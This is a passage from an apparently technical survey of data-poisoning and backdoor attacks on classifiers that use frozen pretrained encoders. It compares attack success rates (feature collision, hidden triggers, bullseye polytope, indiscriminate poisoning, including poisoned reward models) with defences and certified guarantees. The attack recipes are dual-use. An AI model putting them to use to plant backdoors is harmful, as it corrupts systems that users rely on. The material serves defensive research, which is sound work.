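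Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poisoned image failed when all layers of a small pretrained network were trained on CIFAR-10. Training changed the network's early filters until the poisoned image's features again resembled those of its own class, while the chosen image's features stayed where they were. The boundary between the classes hardly moved, whereas in the frozen case it had rotated by 23 degrees on average. To succeed against full training, the attacker needed about 50 poisoned images, each blended with a copy of the chosen image at 30% strength. Even then, the attack got a bird classified as a dog only about 60% of the time. The frozen and full-training experiments used different networks and datasets, so the gap between 100% and 60% success is not due to freezing alone, but the shift in features explains why freezing helps the attacker.

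### Hidden triggers

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) extends feature collision, which affects one image, to a backdoor that works on new images. The attacker pastes a trigger onto images of a source class, computes their features, and then alters images of the target class, by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, until they have the same features. The poisoned images have correct labels and show no trigger, so the trigger stays secret until the attacker uses it.

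Saha and colleagues froze AlexNet, trained only its last layer to separate two ImageNet classes, and averaged the results over ten random pairs of classes. They added 100 poisoned images, about 6% of the training set, to the 800 genuine images of the target class. The trigger was a 30 × 30 pixel patch at a random position in a 224 × 224 image. The poisoned classifier assigned 56% of new patched source-class images to the target class, while a head trained on clean data misclassified 1.3% of the same images. Accuracy on unpatched images stayed at 98%.

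They also ran BadNets on the same frozen encoder:

| Poisoned images added | Attack success, BadNets | Attack success, hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Hiding the trigger therefore barely weakened the attack. A single linear layer also learned the visible BadNets patch, although this patch covered more of the image than the one that mostly failed on DINOv2.

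The hidden trigger was weaker when more of the network was retrained. In a variant that matched features from an earlier layer, the attack succeeded on 50% of images when only the last layer was trained, and on 35% when the last three layers were retrained from scratch. With 20 classes, the trigger worked on 69% of images from one chosen source class, but on 31% when the attacker wanted it to work on images from every class.

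Saha and colleagues tried to detect the poison with spectral signatures, a method that flags samples standing out along the main direction of variation in the features. For eight of the ten pairs, it removed 135 images, none of which were among the 100 poisoned ones.

### Surrounding the chosen image

An exact collision in one encoder is usually not a collision in another. To attack an encoder they cannot inspect, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounded the chosen image with several poisoned images. Their convex polytope attack looks for poisoned images p₁, …, p_k such that

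g(t) = c₁g(p₁) + … + c_k g(p_k), with every c_j ≥ 0 and the c_j adding up to 1.

If a linear head scores the target class above another class for every poisoned image p_j, it must do the same for t, because the score difference for t is a weighted average of the differences for the poisoned images. The poisoned images can lie much further from t than in a collision, so the attack can tolerate differences between encoders. Zhu and colleagues optimised the poison on several substitute encoders at once. With 1% of the training set poisoned, their attack succeeded more than half the time against networks they had not used in the optimisation.

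In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed that this search stops as soon as t is just inside the group, where a small difference between encoders can push it out again. They fixed all the weights at 1/k, which puts t at the centre. This also removed the slowest step of the computation, cutting the time to craft ten poisoned images from ten hours to seven minutes. With 18 substitute encoders and a head trained on 500 images, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time with five poisoned images and 57.8% with ten, averaged over eight encoders whose weights the attacker did not know. Most failures occurred because genuine images of the true class lay close enough to the chosen image to keep its label correct.

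These attacks require the attacker to know the exact test image, which is a practical weakness. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that mirroring the chosen image cut the success rate of feature collision to 7%, from 92% in their unmirrored test, which trained all layers. Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the features of several photographs of one object. With five views of a car, their attack succeeded on about half of the views it had not used.

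### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A collision places an image labelled "dog" among the fish in feature space, and the user can look for such mismatches. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed each training image whose label was not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours. The filter needs little extra computation with a frozen encoder, because the user has to compute the features anyway.

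The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 convex-polytope images along with 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded afterwards. The poisoned images lie close together, so if k is small, their nearest neighbours can be mostly other poisoned images with the same label, and the filter may keep them. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a k between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. If the classes differ in size, they advise duplicating images of the smaller classes before filtering.

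Bullseye polytope was harder to remove. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, k = 10 completely stopped attacks that used five poisoned images, but attacks with ten still succeeded 26.5% of the time, and stopping them required a k of about 22. The filter failed in most cases when the poisoned images outnumbered the genuine images of the chosen image's true class. It was also less effective when the chosen image belonged to none of the classes, as when somebody wants a forbidden object to pass as a permitted one. When the chosen images were flowers and the target class was "ship", the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at k = 50. Stopping it completely required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean images out of 500.

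Neither study tested the filter against hidden triggers. The filter should work if triggered images keep features close to those of their source class, because they would then lie among images with a different label. It would fail if the trigger moved them into their own cluster, where each poisoned image's nearest neighbours would be other poisoned images. An attacker who knew about the filter could aim for such a cluster, but Aghakhani and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know about it.

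### Frozen features against training from scratch

The original papers used different networks, poisoning rates and limits on visible change, so their success rates are hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the attacks under common rules. No pixel could change by more than 8 brightness levels, and any trigger was a 5 × 5 patch. For the CIFAR-10 tests with a frozen encoder, they pretrained the encoder on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear head on 2,500 images, 25 of them (1%) poisoned. For training from scratch, they used all 50,000 images and poisoned 500, also 1%. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows attack success in percent.

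| Attack | CIFAR-10: known encoder | Unknown encoder | From scratch | TinyImageNet: known encoder | Unknown encoder | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Hidden trigger | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Label-consistent | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

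All three attacks that target the features of a single image succeeded most often against a known frozen encoder. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time against a frozen encoder and about 2% of the time against a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, though the larger number of genuine images used when training from scratch may explain part of this difference. Full training is also vulnerable to Witches' Brew, an attack designed for it, which succeeded 26% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 32% on TinyImageNet.

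Hidden triggers did far worse here than in the experiments of Saha and colleagues, who allowed twice as much change per pixel and used only two classes in their main test. The low rates in the "unknown encoder" columns may partly reflect ordinary errors. Without any attack, a ten-class model with 70% accuracy would assign about 3% of images to any given wrong class if its errors were spread evenly.

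### Keeping the encoder secret

In the benchmark, bullseye polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 8.5% when the user's encoder differed from the attacker's, which suggests that keeping the encoder secret is a strong defense. Aghakhani and colleagues reused the benchmark's poison against a ResNet-18 of the same design but with different weights, and it succeeded only 10% of the time. An attacker therefore gains little from knowing the design without the weights. This favours encoders that users train themselves and never publish.

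But the benchmark gave the attacker only one encoder. Aghakhani and colleagues achieved their 42.5% with 18 substitutes, also against unknown weights, though they allowed three times as much change per pixel. Their substitutes were pretrained on the same images as the user's encoder. When the pretraining images did not overlap, success fell to between 20% and 25%. That is still a considerable risk from five poisoned images, although both sets of pretraining images came from the same dataset, which helps the attacker. Secrecy therefore works best when it covers the pretraining images as well as the weights.

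A user who downloads a public encoder can keep secret only which one they chose. Few encoders are popular, so an attacker who can optimize poison on 18 networks at once could include most of the likely candidates. Each extra encoder makes the search harder, because the same small change has to produce the right features in all of them. It is unclear how much harder the search becomes with large current encoders, but hiding this choice is probably a weak defense.

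Using several encoders has a similar limit. Suppose a user trains one head on each of three encoders and takes a majority vote. If the attacker targets only one encoder and the benchmark's CIFAR-10 rates apply independently, the attack fools at least two heads about 14% of the time, compared with 85% for a single head on the targeted encoder. If the attacker knows all three encoders and fools each head independently 85% of the time, the vote fails 94% of the time, which is worse than using one encoder. A real attacker would probably do less well against three encoders at once, and the failures would not be independent. Even so, a vote helps only if at least some encoders are hard to attack. Voting among heads trained on separate parts of the data is a different method that can provide certificates.

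### Collision attacks on newer systems

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) extends feature collision beyond small image classifiers to reward models, which score generated images so that an image generator can learn what people prefer. Many of these models rely on a frozen encoder from CLIP or from BLIP, another model that links images and text. The attacker supplies preference data containing an image that looks harmless but has the features of an unwanted concept, so that the reward model learns to score this concept highly for certain prompts. Some of the attacked systems contain several frozen image encoders, but matching the features of the largest was enough. This is a further reason not to count on extra encoders for protection unless each one influences the result.

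*DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the hidden-trigger method to speech classification. The attacker alters recordings of the target class until their features match those of source-class recordings that contain a trigger. These two papers show that the method works on other data and newer encoders. Neither reports a success rate for a linear image classifier on DINOv2 or DINOv3, and the older rates cannot be assumed to apply. A stronger encoder may separate the classes so widely that a small change to a dog image cannot move its features among those of fish images. But a large public encoder also lets the attacker compute exact gradients for the search, which a small substitute model cannot provide.

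### Lowering accuracy for everyone

Some attackers want to make the classifier less accurate in general. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, studied this aim with a frozen encoder, a linear head and an attacker who knows the encoder, the training data and the training procedure. Their strongest attack has three steps:

1. Choose head weights Ŵ that classify badly.
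2. Find poisoned features for which the gradients of the loss on the clean data and on the poison cancel at Ŵ.
3. Find ordinary-looking images that have those features.

The second step relies on the fact that training a linear head with the usual cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so any weights at which the gradient is zero minimize the training loss. If the gradients cancel exactly at Ŵ, no overall gradient moves ordinary training away from it. In a deep network, training may not end at such a point.

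An attack in feature space stops after the second step and inserts the feature vectors directly, while an attack in input space has to supply images. Lu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 in two settings. In the same-dataset setting, a ResNet-18 encoder was pretrained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels. In the transfer setting, a ResNet-50 encoder was pretrained on ImageNet. The attacker added 1,500 poisoned samples to 50,000 clean ones. Without an attack, accuracy was 89.7% in the same-dataset setting and 93.0% in the transfer setting. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

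| Attack | Same dataset | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Images computed directly, no limits on pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Images computed directly, kept close to real ones | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Images matched to the poisoned features | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| The same, after removing abnormal images | – | 7.2 |

The head was easy to ruin, but the encoder prevented most of the damage. Without limits, the poisoned images had pixel values 100 to 290 times larger than normal, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The 21.5-point loss also depended heavily on abnormal images, which made up 12% of the poison. Removing them with a simple check reduced the loss to 7.2 points. A user who accepts ready-made feature files from contributors loses the encoder's protection and is exposed to the attack in the first row.

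Matching features is harder here than in a collision, probably because the features that would ruin a head may not correspond to any natural image, while the features used in a collision come from a real one.

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer is more vulnerable and suggest the difference between pretraining and task images as a cause. Their experiment cannot isolate that cause because the transfer encoder was also larger, produced four times as many features, and took enlarged images, which gave the attacker 49 times as many pixels to adjust. Results on tissue slides do support their explanation. The filtered attack lowered accuracy there by 15.3 points with the same ImageNet encoder and the same 3% of added poison, although the training set was only a tenth as large. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer with 98.9% clean accuracy lost 6.3 points and a CLIP encoder lost 7.1, so better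 clean accuracy gave little extra protection.

### What freezing gives up

Lu and colleagues also tested an unlearnable-examples attack, in which the attacker adds faint noise to every training image, computed so that the noise predicts the label. A network trained on these images normally learns to rely on the noise and performs badly on clean ones. Each cell gives accuracy on clean test images before and after the attack.

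| What the user trains | Encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Encoder pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from random weights, no pretraining | 94.8% → 19.9% | 94.4% → 18.9% |
| Whole network from pretrained weights | 95.2% → 68.8% | 95.1% → 66.1% |
| Linear head only | 89.7% → 82.2% | 93.0% → 85.2% |

Freezing the encoder reduced the loss from about 75 points to less than 8, even though the attacker could alter every image and computed the noise for that encoder. Pretraining alone provided much of the protection, and freezing added more. Lu and colleagues tried only one method of computing the noise, so other methods might do more damage.

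Freezing the encoder weakens attacks that rely on training labels to change its features, but it helps an attacker who can compute those features in advance. Because the encoder never changes, it cannot learn to separate a poisoned image from the image it imitates. This trade-off is worst for a user with a public encoder and a few hundred labelled images, since the attacker knows the features and the head has enough weights to fit a few unusual samples. For that user, a neighbour filter is the defence that takes the least effort to add, but it becomes unreliable if an attacker can supply more images than the genuine classes contain.

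## Training the head so that false labels count for less

A neighbour filter removes suspicious samples before training starts. Another option is to keep the encoder frozen and change how the head learns, so that a false label has less influence on its weights. Plain linear probing leaves room for improvement, since the Blended attack still succeeded on 17.8% of images with logistic regression on DINOv2. Researchers have designed many defenses against poisoned training data, but nearly all are for networks trained end to end.

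### Why older defenses do not carry over

Zhang and colleagues tried several older defenses on small frozen encoders with their three-layer head. Detection methods flag suspicious samples so that the user can remove them and retrain. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for outliers in the features, while ASSET compares losses. It trains a model on the untrusted data while making it unlearn a small clean set, so that only the poison should still have a low loss. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images:

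| Detection method | BadNets: poison removed | BadNets: attack success after retraining | Blended: poison removed | Blended: attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2% | – | 89.1% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 76.0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 39.2% |
| ASSET, given 1,000 clean samples | 32.2% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 87.1% |

Spectral signatures reduced attack success the most, but they also removed 37% of the clean images, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points. Confusion training, which is related to ASSET and also received 1,000 clean samples, found no poison.

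The cluster-based methods fail because the poisoned samples form no separate cluster when only the head is trained. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ASSET and confusion training to the small number of trainable weights. A head cannot unlearn the clean samples without also unlearning the poisoned ones, so many clean samples keep a low loss.

Other defenses try to suppress the poison during training. Anti-backdoor learning isolates the samples whose loss falls fastest and then makes the model unlearn them. Causality-inspired defense first trains a model meant to pick up the backdoor, then a second model whose features share as little information as possible with the first. Both rely on the network learning poisoned samples faster than clean ones, which did not happen when only the head was trainable. The table shows accuracy, then attack success, on the GTSRB traffic signs. The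 two defenses have separate baselines because their results come from separate runs.

| Defense | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% / 91.1% | 77.6% / 83.1% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 1% of samples isolated | 46.7% / 64.9% | 46.6% / 49.8% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, 20% isolated | 14.3% / 68.1% | 10.4% / 38.7% |
| None (second run) | 79.2% / 96.4% | 77.1% / 92.1% |
| Causality-inspired defense, first model trained for 1 pass | 75.1% / 93.8% | 74.6% / 89.8% |
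| Causality-inspired defense, first model trained for 9 passes | 61.5% / 77.5% | 51.9% / 54.9% |

Anti-backdoor learning isolated the wrong samples. The training set had 39,209 images, about 560 of them poisoned. The 392 images whose loss fell fastest included none poisoned by BadNets. The top 3,920 included 36 poisoned images, while a random selection of that size would have included about 56. The unlearning step therefore mostly erased what the model had learned from clean images.

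Repairing the head after training did no better, even with trusted data. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean samples, reduced accuracy on GTSRB from about 82% to 22% when given a clean tenth of the training set. This suggests that its settings suit whole networks rather than small heads. Against BadNets, training a new head on the same clean tenth, as in one step of the T-Core framework, gave 78.7% accuracy and a 4.1% attack success rate.

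All these tests used weak encoders on which the attacks were already very successful without a defense. The older methods may do better on DINOv2, but the cause of their failure would remain, because a frozen DINOv2 doesn't form new clusters either.

### VIBE: treating the true labels as unknown

Sabolić and colleagues designed VIBE, short for variational inference for backdoor elimination, so that it does not have to decide which samples are poisoned. Every sample has an observed label y, which may be false, and a clean label l, which nobody observes. The probability of the observed label is

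p(y | x) = Σ_l p(y | l, x) · p(l | x).

The factor p(l | x) is the classifier the user wants. The factor p(y | l, x) describes how clean labels turn into observed ones, including any false labels from an attacker. Suppose an image of a dog with the attacker's trigger is labeled "cat". The model can fit this label by classifying the image as a cat, or by classifying it as a dog and using p(y | l, x) to account for some dogs being labeled "cat". With the second fit, the classifier does not learn the false label.

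The frozen version of VIBE leaves the encoder unchanged and scales its features to length 1, giving a vector v on the unit sphere. Each class has a prototype μ_l, also of length 1, and the classifier is

p(l | x) ∝ π_l · exp(κ μ_l · v),

where π_l is the expected share of class l and κ is a constant, set to 10 or 20 depending on the number of classes. This is still a linear head, with κμ_l as the weights for class l and ln π_l as the bias. But each row of weights has a fixed length, so the head can't put a large weight on the trigger's direction without reducing the weight it puts on the features of the class itself. Ordinary logistic regression has that limit only if the user adds a penalty.

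Each observed label y also has a prototype η_y, which the frozen version fixes at the average feature vector of all samples with that label, including falsely labeled ones. VIBE's simpler variant makes the observed label depend only on the clean class, through the similarity between η_y and μ_l. The full variant also lets the label depend on the image.

Training alternates between inferring a clean label, called a pseudo-label, for every training sample and fitting the head to these pseudo-labels.

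#### Assigning pseudo-labels by optimal transport

For every sample i and class l, the current model gives a score P_il = p(y_i | l, x_i) · p(l | x_i). Assigning each sample to its highest-scoring class could let the target class absorb all the poisoned samples, so VIBE gives every class a limited capacity. This makes the assignment an optimal transport problem, in which the samples' weight is distributed among the classes at the lowest total cost without changing the classes' fixed capacities. Each of the N samples has a weight of 1/N, class l has a capacity of π_l, and the cost of placing sample i in class l is −ln P_il.

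In a simple example, there are four images and two classes, and each class can hold two images. Image D shows a dog, contains a trigger, and is falsely labeled "cat".

| Image | Observed label | Score for cat | Score for dog | Assigned to cat, λ = 1 | Assigned to cat, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cat | cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 83% | 100% |
| B, a cat | cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 68% | 92% |
| C, a dog | dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6% | 0% |
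| D, a dog with a trigger | cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44% | 8% |

Judged separately, A, B and D would all be labelled "cat", but only two can be. Moving A to "dog" would add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the total negative log-probability, moving B would add 1.4, and moving D would add 0.4. Moving D adds the least, so D gets its true label back even though it scored higher for "cat".

The last two columns show soft assignments, which come from adding an entropy term to the problem. If Q_il is the weight that goes from sample i to class l, VIBE minimises

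Σ_il Q_il (−ln P_il) − (1/λ) H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the assignment. A small λ spreads each sample over several classes, and a large λ makes the assignment almost all-or-nothing. Sabolić and colleagues use λ = 25. The solution takes little code: raise every score to the power λ, then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each sample has a weight of 1/N and each class is exactly full.

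#### Updating the head

With pseudo-labels q_il = N · Q_il, gradient descent then adjusts the prototypes to reduce

−Σ_il q_il [ ln p(l | x_i) + ln p(y_i | l, x_i) ].

The first term trains the classifier on the pseudo-labels, and the second trains the model to account for the observed labels. According to the supplement by Sabolić and colleagues, training on a frozen encoder takes 15,000 updates with 1,024 samples each, and the pseudo-labels are recomputed every 500 updates. On ImageNet-1k, one round of optimal transport took 36.5 seconds and 10.5 GB of GPU memory, so 30 rounds take about 18 minutes. After training, the user keeps only the prototypes μ_l and the class shares π_l.

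### Results on DINOv2

The comparison used the large DINOv2 encoder and the attacks that had still produced backdoors with logistic regression, weak ones on CIFAR-10 and a strong one on CIFAR-100. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success, averaged over the attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.1% / 6.7% | 60.6% / 57.7% | 78.8% / 3.7% |
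| Decoupling method | 99.3% / 3.0% | 90.7% / 3.8% | 81.6% / 1.0% |
| VIBE, simpler variant | 99.3% / 0.1% | 92.3% / 0.0% | 83.0% / 0.0% |
| VIBE, full variant | 99.3% / 0.2% | 91.6% / 0.6% | 81.3% / 0.1% |

The simpler variant's worst result was 0.6%, for Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. At 99.2% accuracy, a mild general bias towards the target class could explain a rate of that size. VIBE was also more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets, so its only drawback for the user is some extra training time.

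The limit on class size probably explains much of the gain on CIFAR-100. With 10% of the training set poisoned, up to 5,500 images carry the target label, but the limit is only about 500 images per class if all classes are equally large. Optimal transport must assign the other 5,000 to other classes, and their features point to their true classes. The fixed length of the weights may also help. Sabolić and colleagues did not test these parts separately on a frozen encoder, so a logistic regression with length-normalised features and balanced classes might achieve some of the same improvement.

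The results also depend on the encoder. When Sabolić and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 encoder trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and then retrained the whole network, Adap-Blend succeeded 36.7% of the time against the simpler variant. The near-perfect results therefore apply to VIBE on a strong encoder, and nobody has tested VIBE on a small frozen encoder like the one Zhang and colleagues used.

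#### Clean-label poison

Inferring the true label does not help when the observed label is already correct. In tests with the retrained encoder, VIBE alone left attack success at 45.0% for SIG and 89.3% for CLBA. Sabolić and colleagues therefore filter the data first. They link each sample to its 50 nearest neighbours in feature space, split the resulting network into one more community than there are classes, and delete the most remote community if its distance from the others exceeds a threshold. Adding this filter reduced attack success to 14.7% for SIG and 14.1% for CLBA, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

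The filter works only if the attacker's distortions move the poisoned images away from all the clean ones. A feature collision instead places a poisoned image among clean images of another class. VIBE might neutralise that attack by giving the image the label of its neighbours. With the retrained encoder, VIBE reduced the success of Witches' Brew, another attack on single test images, from 50% to 0%. But Witches' Brew targets full training, so this result is weak evidence of how VIBE would handle collisions in a frozen encoder.

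### Simpler losses and filters

Symmetric cross-entropy changes only one line of training code. If p_y is the probability the head gives to the observed label, ordinary cross-entropy is −ln p_y, and the symmetric version adds a term proportional to 1 − p_y. The gradient on the observed label's score has magnitude 1 − p_y for the ordinary loss and is proportional to p_y(1 − p_y) for the added term. When the head gives a label a probability of only 5%, the ordinary gradient is therefore close to its maximum, while the added term contributes very little. Combining the two gives relatively more influence to labels that the head already rates as more probable.

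In Huang and colleagues' own experiment, symmetric cross-entropy helped less against the other attacks than against Blended. Attack success fell from 9.5% to 7.1% for WaNet and from 5.9% to 5.4% for the label-consistent attack, and stayed at about 5% for BadNets. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in every case. Symmetric cross-entropy is therefore a sensible default, though it doesn't fully remove the backdoor.

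Dropping the samples with the highest loss is more drastic. Huang and colleagues also chose symmetric cross-entropy because it widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned samples, making this filter more reliable. Retraining the head on only the half of the samples with the lowest loss reduced attack success further, but lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. The filter ignores class, so it probably removes more images from difficult classes such as cats than from easy ones.

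On DINOv2, the complete decoupling method, which relies on this filter, held six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to success rates of 0.2% or less. The seventh, Adap-Blend, succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% against logistic regression with no filter. As with the in-house encoder, the poison probably had a low loss and ended up in the trusted half. If so, the filter removed difficult clean samples and increased the poison's share of the remaining labels. Blended also had success rates of 8.5% on CIFAR-100 and 4.3% on ImageNet-1k.

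### Density models and CLIP as a check on the labels

Two other methods use frozen features to sort the data but then train a complete network on the sorted data. Their success rates therefore do not measure linear probing, although a user could sort the data the same way before training a head.

*Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2024) introduced GSSD, which fits a separate probability density to the features of each labelled class. If an attacker has labelled dogs, ships and trucks as "airplane", the airplane density also covers the regions where their features lie. The likely target is therefore the class whose density is unusually high for samples from other classes. GSSD then compares each sample's density under its own label with its highest density under any other label. A dog image containing the trigger and labelled "airplane"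 fits the dog density better, so GSSD relabels it "dog". For clean-label attacks that push images away from all natural classes, GSSD reverses the test and removes the outliers.

On CIFAR-10, GSSD kept attack success at an average of 0.5% over seven attacks, including 0.2% for Adap-Blend, with 92.6% accuracy. Features from CLIP worked about as well as features from an encoder trained on the poisoned data, so the self-supervised stage may be unnecessary. A small two-layer classifier on the same features could not identify the target class, but when given that class, it sorted the samples almost as well as the density models did. The density models therefore help mainly by identifying the target class.

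Removing suspicious samples with GSSD was not enough to protect a complete network. A network trained on the remaining samples still gave the attacker's label to 95.9% of BadNets images and 51.0% of Blended images. Fine-tuning on the poisoned images with corrected labels reduced these rates to 0.1% and 0.8%, because such images teach the network to ignore the trigger. The same method should work for a linear head, but the experiment did not include one.

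CLIP can also check labels directly. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use zero-shot CLIP to compute a loss for each training label. The loss is high when CLIP assigns the label a low probability, which suggests that the label is false. To catch clean-label poison, they also train an ordinary network on the untrusted data for five passes and flag the samples with the lowest loss. They then fine-tune a fully trained, poisoned network to fit the clean samples, unlearn the suspicious ones and match CLIP's predictions on those.

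Attack success on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.2% across 11 attacks. Sorting the data took one minute and the repair took under two, on top of the 17 minutes needed to train the poisoned network. A user with a frozen encoder could use the CLIP check unchanged. The low-loss check needs a fully trainable network, because poisoned examples are not learned noticeably faster than clean ones when only the head trains.

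CLIP does not have to be very accurate for this purpose. Xu and colleagues added noise until it classified only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and attack success still stayed at or below 5%. But the defense failed on SVHN, a ten-class dataset of house-number photographs. CLIP scored 13.4% there, barely better than guessing, and an attack called BPP succeeded on every triggered image. A backdoor inside CLIP did not pass to the repaired network, even when it used the same trigger and target as the poisoned dataset. However, that test used only a simple BadNets trigger, which the low-loss check could catch without CLIP.

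### What each method assumes

These methods make different assumptions about how much poison there is and how large the classes are.

| Method | Amount of poison | Class sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cross-entropy | Correct labels must outnumber false ones among similar images | No explicit assumption |
| Dropping the high-loss half | Less than half the data, and mostly hard to fit | No explicit assumption, but difficult classes may lose more samples |
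| VIBE | No set limit; 1% to 10% in the DINOv2 tests on CIFAR | True classes of nearly equal size |
| GSSD | One target class, with enough poison to reveal it and enough genuine images to outweigh it | Keeps a fixed share of the target class |
| CLIP-guided separation | Must fit within a fixed percentage of the data | Repeats samples to restore the original label counts |

VIBE can in principle learn unequal class shares, but its settings make this difficult. The shares come from a softmax of parameters multiplied by 0.02, so one class can be twice as large as another only if their parameters differ by about 35. The test datasets had equal or nearly equal classes. On a medical dataset where 95% of the images are healthy, equal shares would force many healthy images into the disease class. A user who knows the true shares could set them by hand, but estimating them from the observed labels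 is risky because an attacker may have falsified some.

GSSD has trouble when there are very few or very many poisoned images. With only 50 in CIFAR-10, it missed the target class, and BadNets succeeded 99.1% of the time. By default, GSSD accepts the best-scoring 30% of images labeled as the target class as clean. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poison, that would be about 1,650 images, but the class has at most 500 genuine ones. At least 1,150 poisoned images would pass as clean unless the user lowered the percentage.

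Restoring label counts, as the CLIP method does, can cause a similar problem. If the counts come from the poisoned dataset, the target label will still have too many samples, although most of the repeated ones should now be genuine.

### An attacker who knows the encoder

None of these methods has been tested against a trigger computed on the exact frozen encoder the user relies on. The adaptive attacks on the decoupling method, VIBE and GSSD all used substitute encoders. The attack on GSSD succeeded on 0.3% of images, compared with 100% without a defense. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that a trigger strong enough to move images towards the target class also makes them resemble one another, which exposes them as outliers.

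Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows about the CLIP check. One of their attacks mixes two images and labels the result as a third class. CLIP detected that neither image belonged to the third class, and attack success stayed at or below 1.2%. But the attacker did not use CLIP's weights to craft the poison, even though anyone can download them and alter a dog image until it passes the check with the label "cat", much as in a feature collision.

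The same applies to VIBE on DINOv2. A trigger that moved features only part of the way towards the target class could make the false labels look plausible, and optimal transport might then displace genuine images instead of poisoned ones. If a trigger moved the features all the way, even a head trained on clean labels would predict the target class, and no change to the head's training could prevent it.

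## Provable guarantees for classifiers on frozen features

The experiments so far tested defenses against particular attacks, and a new attack could do better. A certificate proves that the prediction for one test image stays the same no matter which training samples an attacker alters, up to a limit of r samples. This holds even if the attacker knows the encoder, the clean data and the training method. Researchers usually report certified accuracy at r, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for at least r altered samples.

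The guarantee also works in reverse, which is how a user would apply it to a training set that may already contain poison. If a prediction made from that set is certified for 20 alterations, and the attacker altered at most 20 samples, the clean training set would have given the same prediction.

### Why freezing the encoder helps

Such proofs are hard to obtain for a whole network, because one false label can influence millions of weights. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods. One is exact but handles only a few hundred training points. The other tracks bounds on every weight, which become too loose to be useful within a few training steps. With a frozen encoder, only the head depends on the untrusted samples, so the user can train a thousand heads or choose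 a training rule simple enough to analyse with a formula.

The training rule matters because a linear head is not automatically easy to analyse. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who knows only that the classifier is linear. The problem is to find the minimum number of labels the attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the training labels but misclassifies a given test sample. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing just two labels was enough to allow a "0" to be classified as a "4".

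### Random label flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, produced the first certificates for individual predictions under data poisoning. For two classes, their method works as follows:

1. Flip each training label at random with probability q, train a head on the result and classify the test image.
2. Consider all possible random flips. The class that wins more often is the prediction, and p is its share of the wins.

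If an attacker changes r labels beforehand, the random flips partly hide the change. The noisy label sets that result from the clean and the poisoned data then overlap, and the overlap shrinks as r grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). The majority cannot change as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

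Certifying many label flips requires an extremely one-sided vote. With q = 12%, a 99% majority certifies only one flip. To certify 175 flips with this formula, the losing class's share would have to be below 10⁻²³⁰, which random sampling could not establish.

Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore train the head by least squares, which makes its output a weighted sum of the labels. If X holds the training features, one row per image, y holds the labels as zeros and ones, and h is the test image's feature vector, the output is

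α · y, with α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h.

The weights α depend only on the features, so random label flips turn the output into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound then limits the probability that this sum falls on the wrong side of ½. The method needs no sampling or repeated training.

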